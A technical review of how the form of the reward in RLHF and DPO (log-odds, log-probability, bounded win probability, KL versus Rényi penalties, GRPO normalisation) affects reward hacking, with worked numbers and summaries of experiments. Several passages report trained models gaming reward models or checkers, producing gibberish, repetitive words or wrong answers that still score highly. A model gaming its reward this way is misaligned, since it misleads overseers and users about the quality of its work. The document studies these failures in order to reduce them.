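Direct preference optimisation, the method of Rafailov and colleagues that trains a policy on comparisons without a reward model, can make the policy more likely to produce responses that no judge has seen. Its loss depends on how much the chosen response has gained on the rejected one. Le Roux and colleagues point out that the loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. Suppose judges prefer A to B, and the policy starts with 40% for each and 20% for C, which no judge has seen. If training takes A to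 20% and B to 2%, the loss falls because A is now ten times as likely as B, but the policy produces C 78% of the time.

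## Bounded and unbounded forms of the reward

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the best policy under a KL penalty unchanged. Stretching one part of the reward scale and squeezing another does change it, even when every response keeps its rank. Suppose a developer knows p, the probability that a response beats the reference response. Several functions of p rank the responses identically and still lead to quite different policies. Three of them matter most here:

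| Reward | As a function of the centred score z | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) | z | Any number |
| log p | log σ(z) | 0 or below |
| p | σ(z) | 0 to 1 |

The middle column applies when the Bradley-Terry model holds. The log-odds reward is then the centred score, so training on it is ordinary RLHF.

### One objective for all three

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a single objective that covers all three. The policy generates a response y, a fixed distribution generates an opponent y′, and training maximises

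E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where Ψ is any function that never decreases. The best policy has the same form as before, with the average of Ψ over opponents in place of the reward:

π⋆(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))]/β)

If the opponent is always the same reference response, the best policy multiplies each initial probability by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) for log-odds, by p^(1/β) for log p, and by exp(p/β) for p, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With B as the reference, equal initial probabilities and β = 1, this gives:

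| Response | p | Policy under log-odds | Policy under log p | Policy under p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Much of this difference comes from the scale of the rewards, because a given β restrains the policy more when the rewards are closer together. With β = 0.2, the reward p produces A, B and C with probabilities of 0.84, 0.12 and 0.04, almost the same as log-odds with β = 1. Adjusting β fails to reconcile the three forms mainly when win probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

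The comparisons alone don't determine which form is right. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, consider evaluations that rate a preferred response higher and weight prompts, responses and opponents by how often they occur. They prove that every such evaluation is the average of some increasing function of the win probability, and any increasing function gives such an evaluation. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, all of these functions have the same best policy.

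When no set of scores fits the preferences, the choice of reward can matter even without a penalty. Suppose there are four responses, A, B, C and D. A beats C 999 times in 1,000 but loses to B and D three times in four. B beats each of the others three times in four. If each of the four is equally likely to be the opponent, and a response ties with itself, the average log-odds are 1.18 for A and 0.82 for B, so the log-odds reward is higher for A. The average win probabilities are 0.50 for A and 0.69 for B, so a reward of p is higher for B, as is a reward of log p.

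Azar and colleagues ran a similar test with a win rate of 0.99. They report that direct preference optimisation picked the lopsided response while a method based on p picked the steady one, and they attribute the difference to the 0.99 win rate. But at that rate the steady response also has the higher average log-odds (0.82 against 0.60), so the shape of the log-odds function can't be the whole explanation.

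### Unanimous judges and the KL penalty

The log-odds of a unanimous preference are infinite. If every judge prefers y to y′, the best policy under the log-odds reward never produces y′, however large β is, so the KL penalty has no effect.

Azar and colleagues consider two responses with equal initial probabilities, one of which always beats the other. The opponent is equally likely to be either response. Each response is therefore compared with itself half the time, with a win probability of 1/2, so the average win probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. With p as the reward, the best policy produces the winner with probability σ(1/(2β)). This is 0.51 for β = 10, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.99 for β = 0.1, so β still controls how far the policy moves. With the log-odds reward, the probability is 1 for all three values of β.

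The log p reward solves half of this problem. A response that always wins gets a harmless reward of 0, but one that always loses gets minus infinity, so the best policy again gives it zero probability at any β.

A dataset with one judgement per pair contains only unanimous pairs, though real unanimity may be rare. Even with five judges, a response that 80% of people prefer wins all five votes about a third of the time. In ordinary RLHF the reward model underfits such data, so the differences between its scores stay finite. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is an important safeguard, and that direct preference optimisation loses it by skipping the reward model.

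Their own method, identity preference optimisation, uses p and also trains directly on comparisons. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it minimises

(log[π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)] − log[π₀(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] − 1/(2β))²

The log-probability of the chosen response therefore rises relative to that of the rejected one by 1/(2β) and then stops. In a test with three responses and one comparison of each pair, direct preference optimisation led the policy to always produce the top response at every β tested. The squared loss kept the policy close to the initial one when β was large. These tests used no prompts or text, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how much it harms a language model.

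### Deriving log p from a goal

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues start from what the trained policy should produce and work backwards to the reward. Their target is the initial policy conditioned on its response being "good". By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x, good) = π₀(y|x) · P(good | x,y) / P(good | x)

The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt. To let the developer adjust the strength of the conditioning, they raise the probability of "good" to a power:

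target(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(good | x,y)^(1/β)

Training with a reward u and a KL penalty multiplies π₀(y|x) by exp(u(x,y)/β) instead. The two policies match if exp(u) equals P(good | x,y), so the reward has to be u = log P(good | x,y), give or take a constant for each prompt. If "good" means "preferred to the reference response", that probability is p. With Bradley-Terry scores the reward is then

u(x,y) = log p = log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref))

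At β = 1, a simple filter produces the target distribution. The developer samples a response from the initial policy, has one judge compare it with the reference, and discards the response if it loses. At β = 0.5, the response has to beat the reference according to two judges who decide independently, which happens with probability p².

The "must" in this derivation depends on the goal. A developer who wants the highest win rate under a given KL penalty should use p as the reward, and one who wants the highest average score should use log-odds. The derivation adds a goal that people can state in words and argue about.

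The reward log p is never positive, because no probability exceeds 1. Even an excellent response has a slightly negative reward, and 0 would mean that it was certain to win. This does no harm in standard training, where the constant cancels, but it can cause trouble in the situations where the zero point matters:

- If a developer gives unfinished responses a fixed reward of 0, they get the best reward possible. A fixed reward of −1 is equivalent to a win probability of 0.37, so the policy would still do better by not finishing whenever it expected to do worse than that.
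- In off-policy training without a baseline, log p pushes the policy away from every response in the data, including the best ones. The reward p pulls the policy towards every response, including the worst.

### Why the curve needs a reference for every prompt

It is tempting to apply log σ directly to the raw scores and skip the reference. For a reward model trained on "good" and "bad" labels this would be correct, since its score is already the log-odds of "good". For a model trained on comparisons, the result depends on the undetermined constant C(x):

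| Constant added to the raw scores | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.13 | −0.69 | −1.31 |
| 10 | −0.00001 | −0.00005 | −0.0001 |
| −10 | −8.00 | −10.00 | −11.00 |

Adding 10 to the raw scores makes the three rewards nearly equal, so the policy learns almost nothing from the prompt. Subtracting 10 leaves gaps of 2 and 1 between the rewards, the same as in the raw scores, so the transformation has no effect. Subtracting the reference score for the same prompt removes C(x) before the transformation is applied.

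The reference score also determines where log σ(z) bends. The curve is nearly straight below the reference and flattens quickly above it.

### Near-certain wins and near-certain losses

The three rewards look very different at the extremes:

| p | Log-odds | log p | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −6.91 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
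| 0.999 | 6.91 | −0.001 | 0.999 |

For low p, log p behaves like the log-odds. For high p, it behaves like p itself, apart from a constant of 1. The effect on the policy is easier to see from relative probabilities. If two responses start out equally likely and β = 1, the best policy favours the better one by these factors:

| Win probabilities of the two responses | Log-odds | log p | p |
|---|---|---|---|
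| 0.001 and 0.01 | 10.1 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 and 0.5 | 99 | 50 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 and 0.99 | 99 | 1.98 | 1.63 |
| 0.99 and 0.999 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Wang and colleagues use the last row to argue against raw scores. If the reference is already good, people would see little difference between a response that beats it 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Yet the policy ends up ten times as likely to produce the second. They also doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell the two apart.

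The first row shows a drawback of bounding the reward from below. A response that wins one time in a thousand may be gibberish, and one that wins one time in a hundred may be a poor but readable attempt, yet their rewards p differ by only 0.009. Because p lies between 0 and 1, any two rewards differ by at most 1, so training can change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 for β = 1.

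A smaller β raises the limit, but it doesn't help to tell bad responses apart. Suppose that on a hard prompt the initial policy produces a terrible response (p = 0.001) 90% of the time, a bad one (p = 0.01) 9% of the time and a fair one (p = 0.5) 1% of the time:

| Reward | Terrible | Bad | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, β = 1 | 8% | 8% | 85% |
| log p, β = 1 | 13% | 13% | 74% |
| p, β = 1 | 89% | 9% | 2% |
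| p, β = 0.1 | 36% | 4% | 60% |

In the last row the fair response is now common, but the terrible one is still nine times as likely as the bad one. Favouring the bad response over the terrible one by a factor of 10 would require a β of about 0.004. The same β would favour p = 0.99 over p = 0.5 by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, so the KL penalty would have almost no effect on ordinary responses.

GRPO reduces this problem for some groups of responses. If a group contains only terrible and bad responses, dividing by its small standard deviation enlarges the difference between their rewards. The problem remains if the group also contains the fair response. In a group with one response of each kind, the terrible and bad responses get advantages of −0.73 and −0.69 under p, compared with −1.11 and −0.21 under log p.

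The lost detail is useful only if the reward model can estimate it reliably. The model may not reliably distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, and the same is true of 0.001 and 0.01, because near-unanimous comparisons give poor estimates of the score gap in either direction. Using log p as the reward therefore relies on the model's fine distinctions at the bottom of the scale and nearly removes them at the top. One reason to accept this asymmetry is that the policy moves towards high rewards, so errors at the top can grow into reward hacking, while training soon moves the policy away from responses at the bottom.

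### Adding up several qualities

Developers often want a response to be good in more than one way, and most add weighted scores from several reward models. But adding raw scores can let an excellent result on one quality make up for a failure on another. Wang and colleagues compare two responses. One beats the helpfulness reference and the harmlessness reference with probability 0.9 each. The other beats the helpfulness reference with probability 0.45 and the harmlessness reference with probability 0.99.

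| Sum of | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.45 and 0.99 | Factor favouring the balanced response, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 4.39 | 4.39 | 1 |
| log p | −0.21 | −0.81 | 1.82 |
| p | 1.80 | 1.44 | 1.43 |

The two responses have equal sums of log-odds, so the reward gives the policy no incentive to produce the balanced one, even though the other loses to its reference on one quality more than half the time.

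Adding log p works like a logical "and". The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, and the product is the probability that the response is good in every respect:

log p₁ + log p₂ = log(p₁ · p₂) = log P(good on both)

That probability is 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other. Adding the two values of p also favours the balanced response here, but a high sum doesn't require a response to be good on both qualities. A response that always wins on one quality and always loses on the other is never good on both, yet its sum is 1, the same as for a response with even chances on both.

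The last step of the formula assumes that, for a given prompt and response, judgements of the two qualities are independent. This concerns only repeated judgements of the same text, so helpful responses may still tend to be more harmful than others across the whole dataset. The assumption fails if, for example, some judges dislike long answers and mark them down on both qualities.

Assuming that the judgements are independent hardly matters in the example. However they are related, the balanced response has a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 of being good on both counts, and the other response has a probability between 0.44 and 0.45. In closer cases, the assumption can change which response ranks higher. A response with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 could be good on both counts anywhere from 20% to 60% of the time, and the formula gives 36%. Overlapping qualities are a more practical worry.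 If a developer adds one reward model for accuracy and another for truthfulness, and the two always agree, the formula counts the same fault twice.

Weights have no clear meaning in this sum, so Wang and colleagues adjust the references instead. A lower reference for one quality makes its reward level off sooner, and training then concentrates on the other quality.

### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiments

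The experiments used two public datasets from Anthropic, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Half of each dataset was used to train a 220-million-parameter reward model, and the other half supplied prompts for reinforcement learning. The policy was a small version of PaLM 2, first fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the helpfulness data. PPO training ran for 20,000 steps at many values of β, once with raw scores and once with log p. Because log p levels off, moving the policy equally far took smaller penalties. For helpfulness, β ran from about 0.02 to 0.14 with log p, compared with 0.09 to 0.29 with raw scores.

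Two automatic judges evaluated the results. One was a larger reward model, trained on the same preference data but not used as a reward. A response won if it scored above the 85th percentile of the initial policy's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other judge was a larger PaLM 2 model, which compared each response with one from the initial policy. It judged each pair eight times in each order, and the majority verdict decided the winner.

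Training with log p gave a higher win rate than training with raw scores at every distance from the initial policy, for both qualities and according to both judges. When policies had moved equally far, the one trained with log p produced fewer responses with very low scores and fewer with very high scores, as the shape of the curve predicts.

They also counted two habits that reward models tend to overrate: writing answers as lists (for helpfulness) and telling the user to talk to a therapist, doctor, lawyer or other professional (for harmlessness). Policies trained on raw scores referred users to professionals more and more as they moved away from the initial policy. Both habits were much less common in policies trained on log p.

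In the experiments that combined the two qualities, they trained only on helpfulness prompts and counted a response as a win if it scored above the initial policy's median on both. They compared the sum of log p with a weighted sum of raw scores, for which they tried nine weightings and reported the best. They also tested each combined reward without reinforcement learning, using it to pick the best of up to 191 responses from the initial policy. The sum of log p won more often in both settings, and its policies scored more evenly on the two qualities.

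Selecting among the initial policy's responses leaves little room for reward hacking, so the gain there probably comes from combining the rewards as a logical "and". As the policies moved further from the initial one, the weighted sum of raw scores got worse and fell further behind.

The evidence has some weak points. No people judged the responses. The larger reward model learned from the same comparisons as the small one, so the two may share some errors. Its measure of success was also close to the log p reward's definition, which is whether a response passes a threshold. In the combined test, a response had to succeed on both qualities, which is itself a logical "and". The PaLM 2 judge is a more independent check on the single qualities, and its results agreed.

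The experiments also compare log p only with raw scores, so they don't show whether a lower bound would have helped or hurt. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with log p and with p. The model trained with p performed better, but the two rewards used different references. The form of the reward may matter less than how well training goes. Zhang and Ranganath found that how well an objective was optimised predicted a policy's performance better than the choices that determine which policy would be best in theory.

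## Whether a bound prevents reward hacking

If a reward model mistakenly gives one response a raw score thousands of points above the rest, that response can dominate the average reward even when the policy almost never writes it. Using a win probability as the reward prevents this, because it can't exceed 1. But a reward model can also make smaller mistakes within the bound, and these seem to cause most of the reward hacking that researchers have observed.

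### Huge errors on rare responses

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. A KL penalty can control X only if extreme errors are rare enough. The distribution of X is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a.

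Suppose the initial policy produces one particular response once in a million times, the reward model wrongly scores it at 10,000, and everything else scores about 0. A policy that produces it once in a thousand times gains

(0.001 − 0.000001) × 10,000 ≈ 10

in average reward, and its KL divergence from the initial policy is

0.001 · log(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 · log(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006

With β = 1, the policy incurs a KL penalty of 0.006 by giving a response with reward 10 once in a thousand times. The other 999 responses are as good as before, so the average true value hardly changes. If the developer caps the reward at 1, the same change adds at most 0.001 to the average reward, which is less than the penalty. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.0006, so a gain of 0.001 would still exceed it. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.006 from the reference policy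 can raise the average reward by at most √(0.006/2) = 0.055.

The same gain in average reward takes less KL at higher scores. If the probability of a score above t falls as t^(−1.5), a score above 10,000 has a probability of one in a million, and a score above a million has a probability of one in a billion. Raising the rarer event's probability to one in 100,000 again adds 10 to the average reward, for a KL of only 0.00008. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed reward, for any target average reward and any KL above zero, some policy reaches that target at that KL. Z(x) in the formula for the best policy is then infinite, so there is no best policy.

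If the probability instead fell as e^(−t), a response scoring 10,000 would be so rare that producing it once in a thousand times would add about 10 to the KL, which is about equal to the gain in average score. The paper proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit.

The bound has to apply to each response's score. If a developer instead bounds the average score, by maximising σ(E[U]) minus the KL penalty, a few enormous errors can push the bounded average close to its ceiling. The objective can then improve only by reducing the KL, so near-optimal policies are again no better than the initial one.

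### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

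Random sampling reveals little about one-in-a-billion events, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and Llama was extremely unlikely to generate it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise average reward by about 0.02. Other searches might find something worse, but this one found nothing close to the response with a reward of 10,000.

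Light tails don't rule out reward hacking, because real errors aren't independent of quality. The paper gives a small counterexample. True value follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with a value between −1 and 1 receive errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all others are scored perfectly. A score of 8 then almost always comes from a middling response with a lucky error, because a response whose value really is 8 is far rarer. As the required score rises, the average true value of the selected responses approaches 1 and goes no higher. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the middling responses the better ones need less luck.)

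A bound doesn't help here because the sigmoid preserves the ranking of the scores, so the response with the lucky error still comes first. A bound also doesn't stop a moderate error from spreading. Suppose the reward model overrates a flourish that appears in 1% of the initial policy's responses, giving those responses a win probability of nearly 1 and the rest 0.5. Under the best policy, the flourish appears in 60% of responses at β = 0.1 and in 99.6% at β = 0.05.

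Bounds can also do harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If the developer clips the agent's rewards to a fixed interval, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### A penalty that notices rare changes

Instead of bounding the reward, a developer can change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α:

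D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log E[(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))^(α−1)]

where the average is over responses from π. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. A higher order charges much more for making any one response thousands of times more likely, as the two changes from the earlier example show:

| Change in probability | Score | Added reward | KL | Rényi, α = 2 | Rényi, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million to one in a thousand | 10,000 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.69 | 4.6 |
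| One in a billion to one in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.00008 | 0.10 | 5.4 |

At order 2, the Rényi divergence still falls as the rewards get more extreme, so the policy can still exploit them, but at order 4 it rises. For this tail, the order has to exceed 3 to prevent the exploit. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the average reward for tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), which can be heavy but are always lighter than the power law in the table.

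The best policy also differs in form, multiplying the initial probability of each response that scores above a threshold t by a weight of (r − t)^(1/(α−1)) and giving all other responses zero probability. With α = 2 and t = −1, the weights for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0. If the three start out equally likely, the policy produces A 75% of the time and never produces C. A response scoring 10,000 would have about 3,300 times A's weight. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would have exp(9,998) times A's weight.

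The first experiment created heavy tails artificially by raising a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. GRPO was used to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on these rewards, and a stronger reward model scored the results. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. The same happened in a second experiment, where the policy searched for meaningless token sequences that fooled a reward model with 8 billion parameters. This exploitation produced heavy tails without any transformation of the scores.

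The coefficient β was 1 throughout, though, and a Rényi divergence with α above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. The higher orders therefore made the penalty stronger as well as changing its shape, and some of the stability may come from the policies changing less.

### Preference As Reward

The most direct test of a bounded reward in RLHF comes from Fu and colleagues. Their method, Preference As Reward, uses the average win probability against M responses sampled from the initial policy:

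reward = [σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y₁)) + … + σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_M))]/M

They argue that the reward should be bounded, because very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict. They also argue that it should rise quickly at first and then flatten, because they found low scores safer to optimise than high ones. The sigmoid of a centred score meets both conditions. Training starts from the initial policy, so centred scores start near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

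They trained Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, judged the trained policies against the supervised model they had started from. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for the length of the responses, both after one epoch (a single pass over the prompts) and at the checkpoint that had won most often on a separate test set:

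| Reward | Bounds | After one epoch (%) | Best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Raw score, standardised by running mean and deviation | None | 0.03 | 69.9 |
| Raw score, clipped to one running deviation around the running mean | Move with the mean | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | Above only | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| Min-max scaling | 0 and 1 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
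| Preference As Reward | 0 and 1 | 70.8 | 69.4 |

Preference As Reward wins by a wide margin in the third column. After a full epoch, the policy trained on raw scores lost almost every comparison. One of its responses, to a request for slides about chip design in aerospace, began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". The methods hardly differ in the fourth column. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and chance could explain the order of the methods. Preference As Reward even scored lower at its "best" checkpoint than at the end.

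The bound therefore gave the developer more time to stop, but did not produce a better model. Fu and colleagues say this too, and add that hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough. (They claim in the abstract a lead of at least 5 points over competing methods, but at the end of the epoch the lead over min-max scaling was 3.8 points with the length adjustment and 4.4 without.) The extra time is still useful to a developer without a trustworthy judge, who won't know when to stop. A developer who can judge ten checkpoints per run can train on raw scores and keep the best one.

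In a second epoch, win rates fell for min-max scaling and for WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, but held steady for Preference As Reward. Preference As Reward also resisted hacking on a second dataset, which contains conversations about helpfulness.

Training looked much the same with one reference response per prompt as with ten. With no reference, when the reward was the sigmoid of the raw score, the policy did much worse. This is expected if each prompt's offset C(x) determines where on the sigmoid its responses fall.

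### Why some bounded rewards failed

Clipping keeps every reward within one standard deviation of the running mean, so at any moment the reward is bounded, as a win probability is. But the mean rises with the policy's scores, and the bounds rise with it, so the policy can keep raising its reward indefinitely. If the running mean is 2 and the running standard deviation is 1, any score above 3 earns 3. Once the policy scores 6 on average, with the same standard deviation, the ceiling is 7, and a response that scores 4 earns the floor of 5. By contrast, when Fu and colleagues capped the reward at a fixed constant, lower caps led to less hacking.

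They also tried a bounded curve that rises late, σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the centred score. It gave lower win rates at first and led to hacking later. The curve is almost flat at z = 0 and steepest at z = 3, where the win probability is already 0.95. In the same experiments, the reward model's win probabilities agreed well with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts only up to about 0.8, so the late curve's reward rose fastest where the reward model was least reliable.

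The log-sigmoid reward, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues derived from the goal of imitating good responses, has an upper bound but still allowed hacking in experiments by Fu and colleagues. Fu and colleagues report a KL coefficient of 0.005, while Wang, Nagpal and colleagues had used roughly four times as much or more. The log-sigmoid was also centred on the 85th percentile of the initial policy's scores, so it kept rewarding improvements for longer than a sigmoid centred on an average response. The result doesn't show how a log-sigmoid reward would perform with the stronger penalty it was designed for.

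The strength of the penalty may also explain part of the success of the bounded rewards. Min-max scaling is a linear transformation that subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range. If scores have ranged from −10 to 10, it divides by 20, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by 20. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the same coefficient acts at least four times as strongly. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced hacking in these experiments. Raw scores, standardised scores, clipped scores and the log-sigmoid all led to hacking when the average raw score reached about 6, a level that min-max scaling and Preference As Reward never reached in the first epoch. It is plausible that the two successful methods mostly slowed the policy down. Separating the effect of the reward's shape from that of the penalty's strength would require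 tuning β for each method and comparing policies that had moved equally far from the reference policy.

With β = 0.005, the bound places almost no limit on the best policy, because the relative probability of two responses can still change by a factor of up to exp(1/β), which is more than 10⁸⁶. Any protection the sigmoid gave must therefore have come from its effect on the course of training.

### Two theorems about variance

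Fu and colleagues support the sigmoid with two theorems. In the first, a judge's verdict is 1 with probability σ(z) and 0 otherwise. Among all rewards whose average for each response is σ(z), the reward that always equals σ(z) gives the least noisy policy gradient. This is true because replacing a random verdict with its average removes the randomness. For response A against B, a single verdict has a variance of 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.11, while the win probability has none.

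But the theorem only compares rewards whose mean is σ(z). The same proof would show that z is the least noisy reward with mean z, and that log σ(z) is the least noisy reward with mean log σ(z). The theorem is therefore a good reason to use a win probability instead of one sampled verdict, but not a reason to prefer a win probability to a centred score. It also doesn't cover subtracting a baseline from the reward, which can make the gradient even less noisy.

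The second theorem concerns the return, the discounted sum of the rewards from one token to the end of the response. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². The experiments used γ = 1, which makes this limit infinite. Rewards can also fall outside that range, because each token's reward includes its share of the KL penalty, whose log-probability ratio has no fixed bound. In practice, the penalty's coefficient of 0.005 keeps these violations small.

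The main point still holds, for a simpler reason. The win probability is given as a reward only once, at the last token, so the return stays between 0 and 1 with or without discounting, and its variance is at most 1/4. This gives the critic an easier target, and its loss was smaller and steadier than with raw scores. But dividing raw scores by a large constant would also shrink the loss, so a small critic loss is not evidence for the sigmoid in particular.

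### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO has no critic, and it undoes much of what a bound is for. Near the upper bound, win probabilities hardly differ, so the pressure on the policy should fade. Dividing by the group's standard deviation brings it back. Here is a group of four responses that all beat the reference easily:

| Centred score | Win probability | Win probability minus group mean | GRPO advantage from win probability | GRPO advantage from raw score |
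|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | −0.0041 | −1.64 | −1.34 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| 7 | 0.9991 | 0.0017 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0023 | 0.91 | 1.34 |

If all four scores were 3 points higher, the win probabilities would differ by at most 0.0003, and the advantages would be the same to within about 0.01. Close to the bound, each extra point of score shrinks the remaining gap to 1 by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor. The sigmoid still compresses the differences among the best responses in the group, but it doesn't produce the gradual levelling-off that Fu and colleagues wanted. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which matters only once the rewards are almost identical.

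*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 and failure 0. The agent also received small rewards when its predictions of the next observation improved and lost the same amount when they got worse, so these rewards could add up to at most 0.1 over an episode. When every attempt in a group failed, the small rewards accounted for most of the remaining differences, and the division enlarged those differences to full size. The agents learned to make their surroundings predictable and stopped completing tasks. Success ended at 1% or below in every case, even when the coefficient on the small rewards was cut from 0.1 to 0.01, because the division cancels the coefficient. When only the division was removed, the agents performed as well as those trained without the extra reward.

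The harm depends on where the noise enters. If the reward model's raw scores are noisy, the sigmoid shrinks the noise along with the real differences, and the division restores both. The bound then gives no protection, but the signal is about as clean as before. Noise can also enter after the sigmoid, for instance when the developer estimates a win probability from a few votes. That noise stays the same size while the real differences shrink, so the division magnifies it. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in the estimated gradient has a floor proportional to the noise variance divided by the variance of the rewards. With the same noise, halving the rewards' standard deviation quadruples that floor.

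In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a recommendation model's reward for each list was the fraction of respondents whose choice it matched. If only one list in a group matches any respondent's choice, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it the same advantage whether it matches one respondent in 40 or all 40. One training run diverged, with its KL rising from 0.6 to 47, while another with a length control trained normally. Using only 0 or 1 as rewards avoids the problem because the standard deviation of any group of eight that contains both is between 0.33 and 0.5.

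One remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, with a Bradley-Terry reward model, this improved win rates and the variety of responses. A developer can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that groups whose rewards are all near the bound count for less than groups whose rewards differ substantially.

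### Reward hacking without a critic

Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they replaced PPO with GRPO. Min-max scaling and standardisation made no difference, since GRPO's advantage already cancels any linear change to the rewards. Preference As Reward did slightly better than raw scores late in training. They suggest that GRPO was stable because it has no critic for large rewards to destabilise.

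Another possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which bounds the weight on each response even when the reward is unbounded. In a group of G responses, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), however extreme the score. The groups in these runs had five responses, so the limit was 2. The runs may also have optimized the reward too weakly to reveal hacking, since the average raw score fell late in training along with the win rate.

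Larger experiments show that training without a critic can still lead to reward hacking. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model with 35 billion parameters on Bradley-Terry rewards, using a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The reward kept rising in both tasks, but the policy's score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 on an outside test of mental health counselling, and from 58.9 to 54.8 on a creative writing test. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies opened with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Because this variant leaves out the division, the results don't show whether the limit it places on each advantage would have helped.

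Bounded rewards have also failed to prevent reward hacking under GRPO. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the reward depended only on whether an imperfect checker accepted an answer. Over a short training run, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and the same pattern appeared in all five repetitions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a judge compared two solutions and gave 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. The policy hacked this reward faster than a reward based on judging each solution separately, because the comparison trained the policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, including those unrelated to correctness.

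Reward hacking seems to depend at least as much on the quality of the reward model as on the form of the reward. In GRPO experiments on models with up to 3 billion parameters, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found less hacking with the strongest reward model than with weaker ones.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Preference As Reward on a larger model. The closest evidence is the test of Pairwise-RL on a 70-billion-parameter model, but that test changed the preference model as well as the reward.

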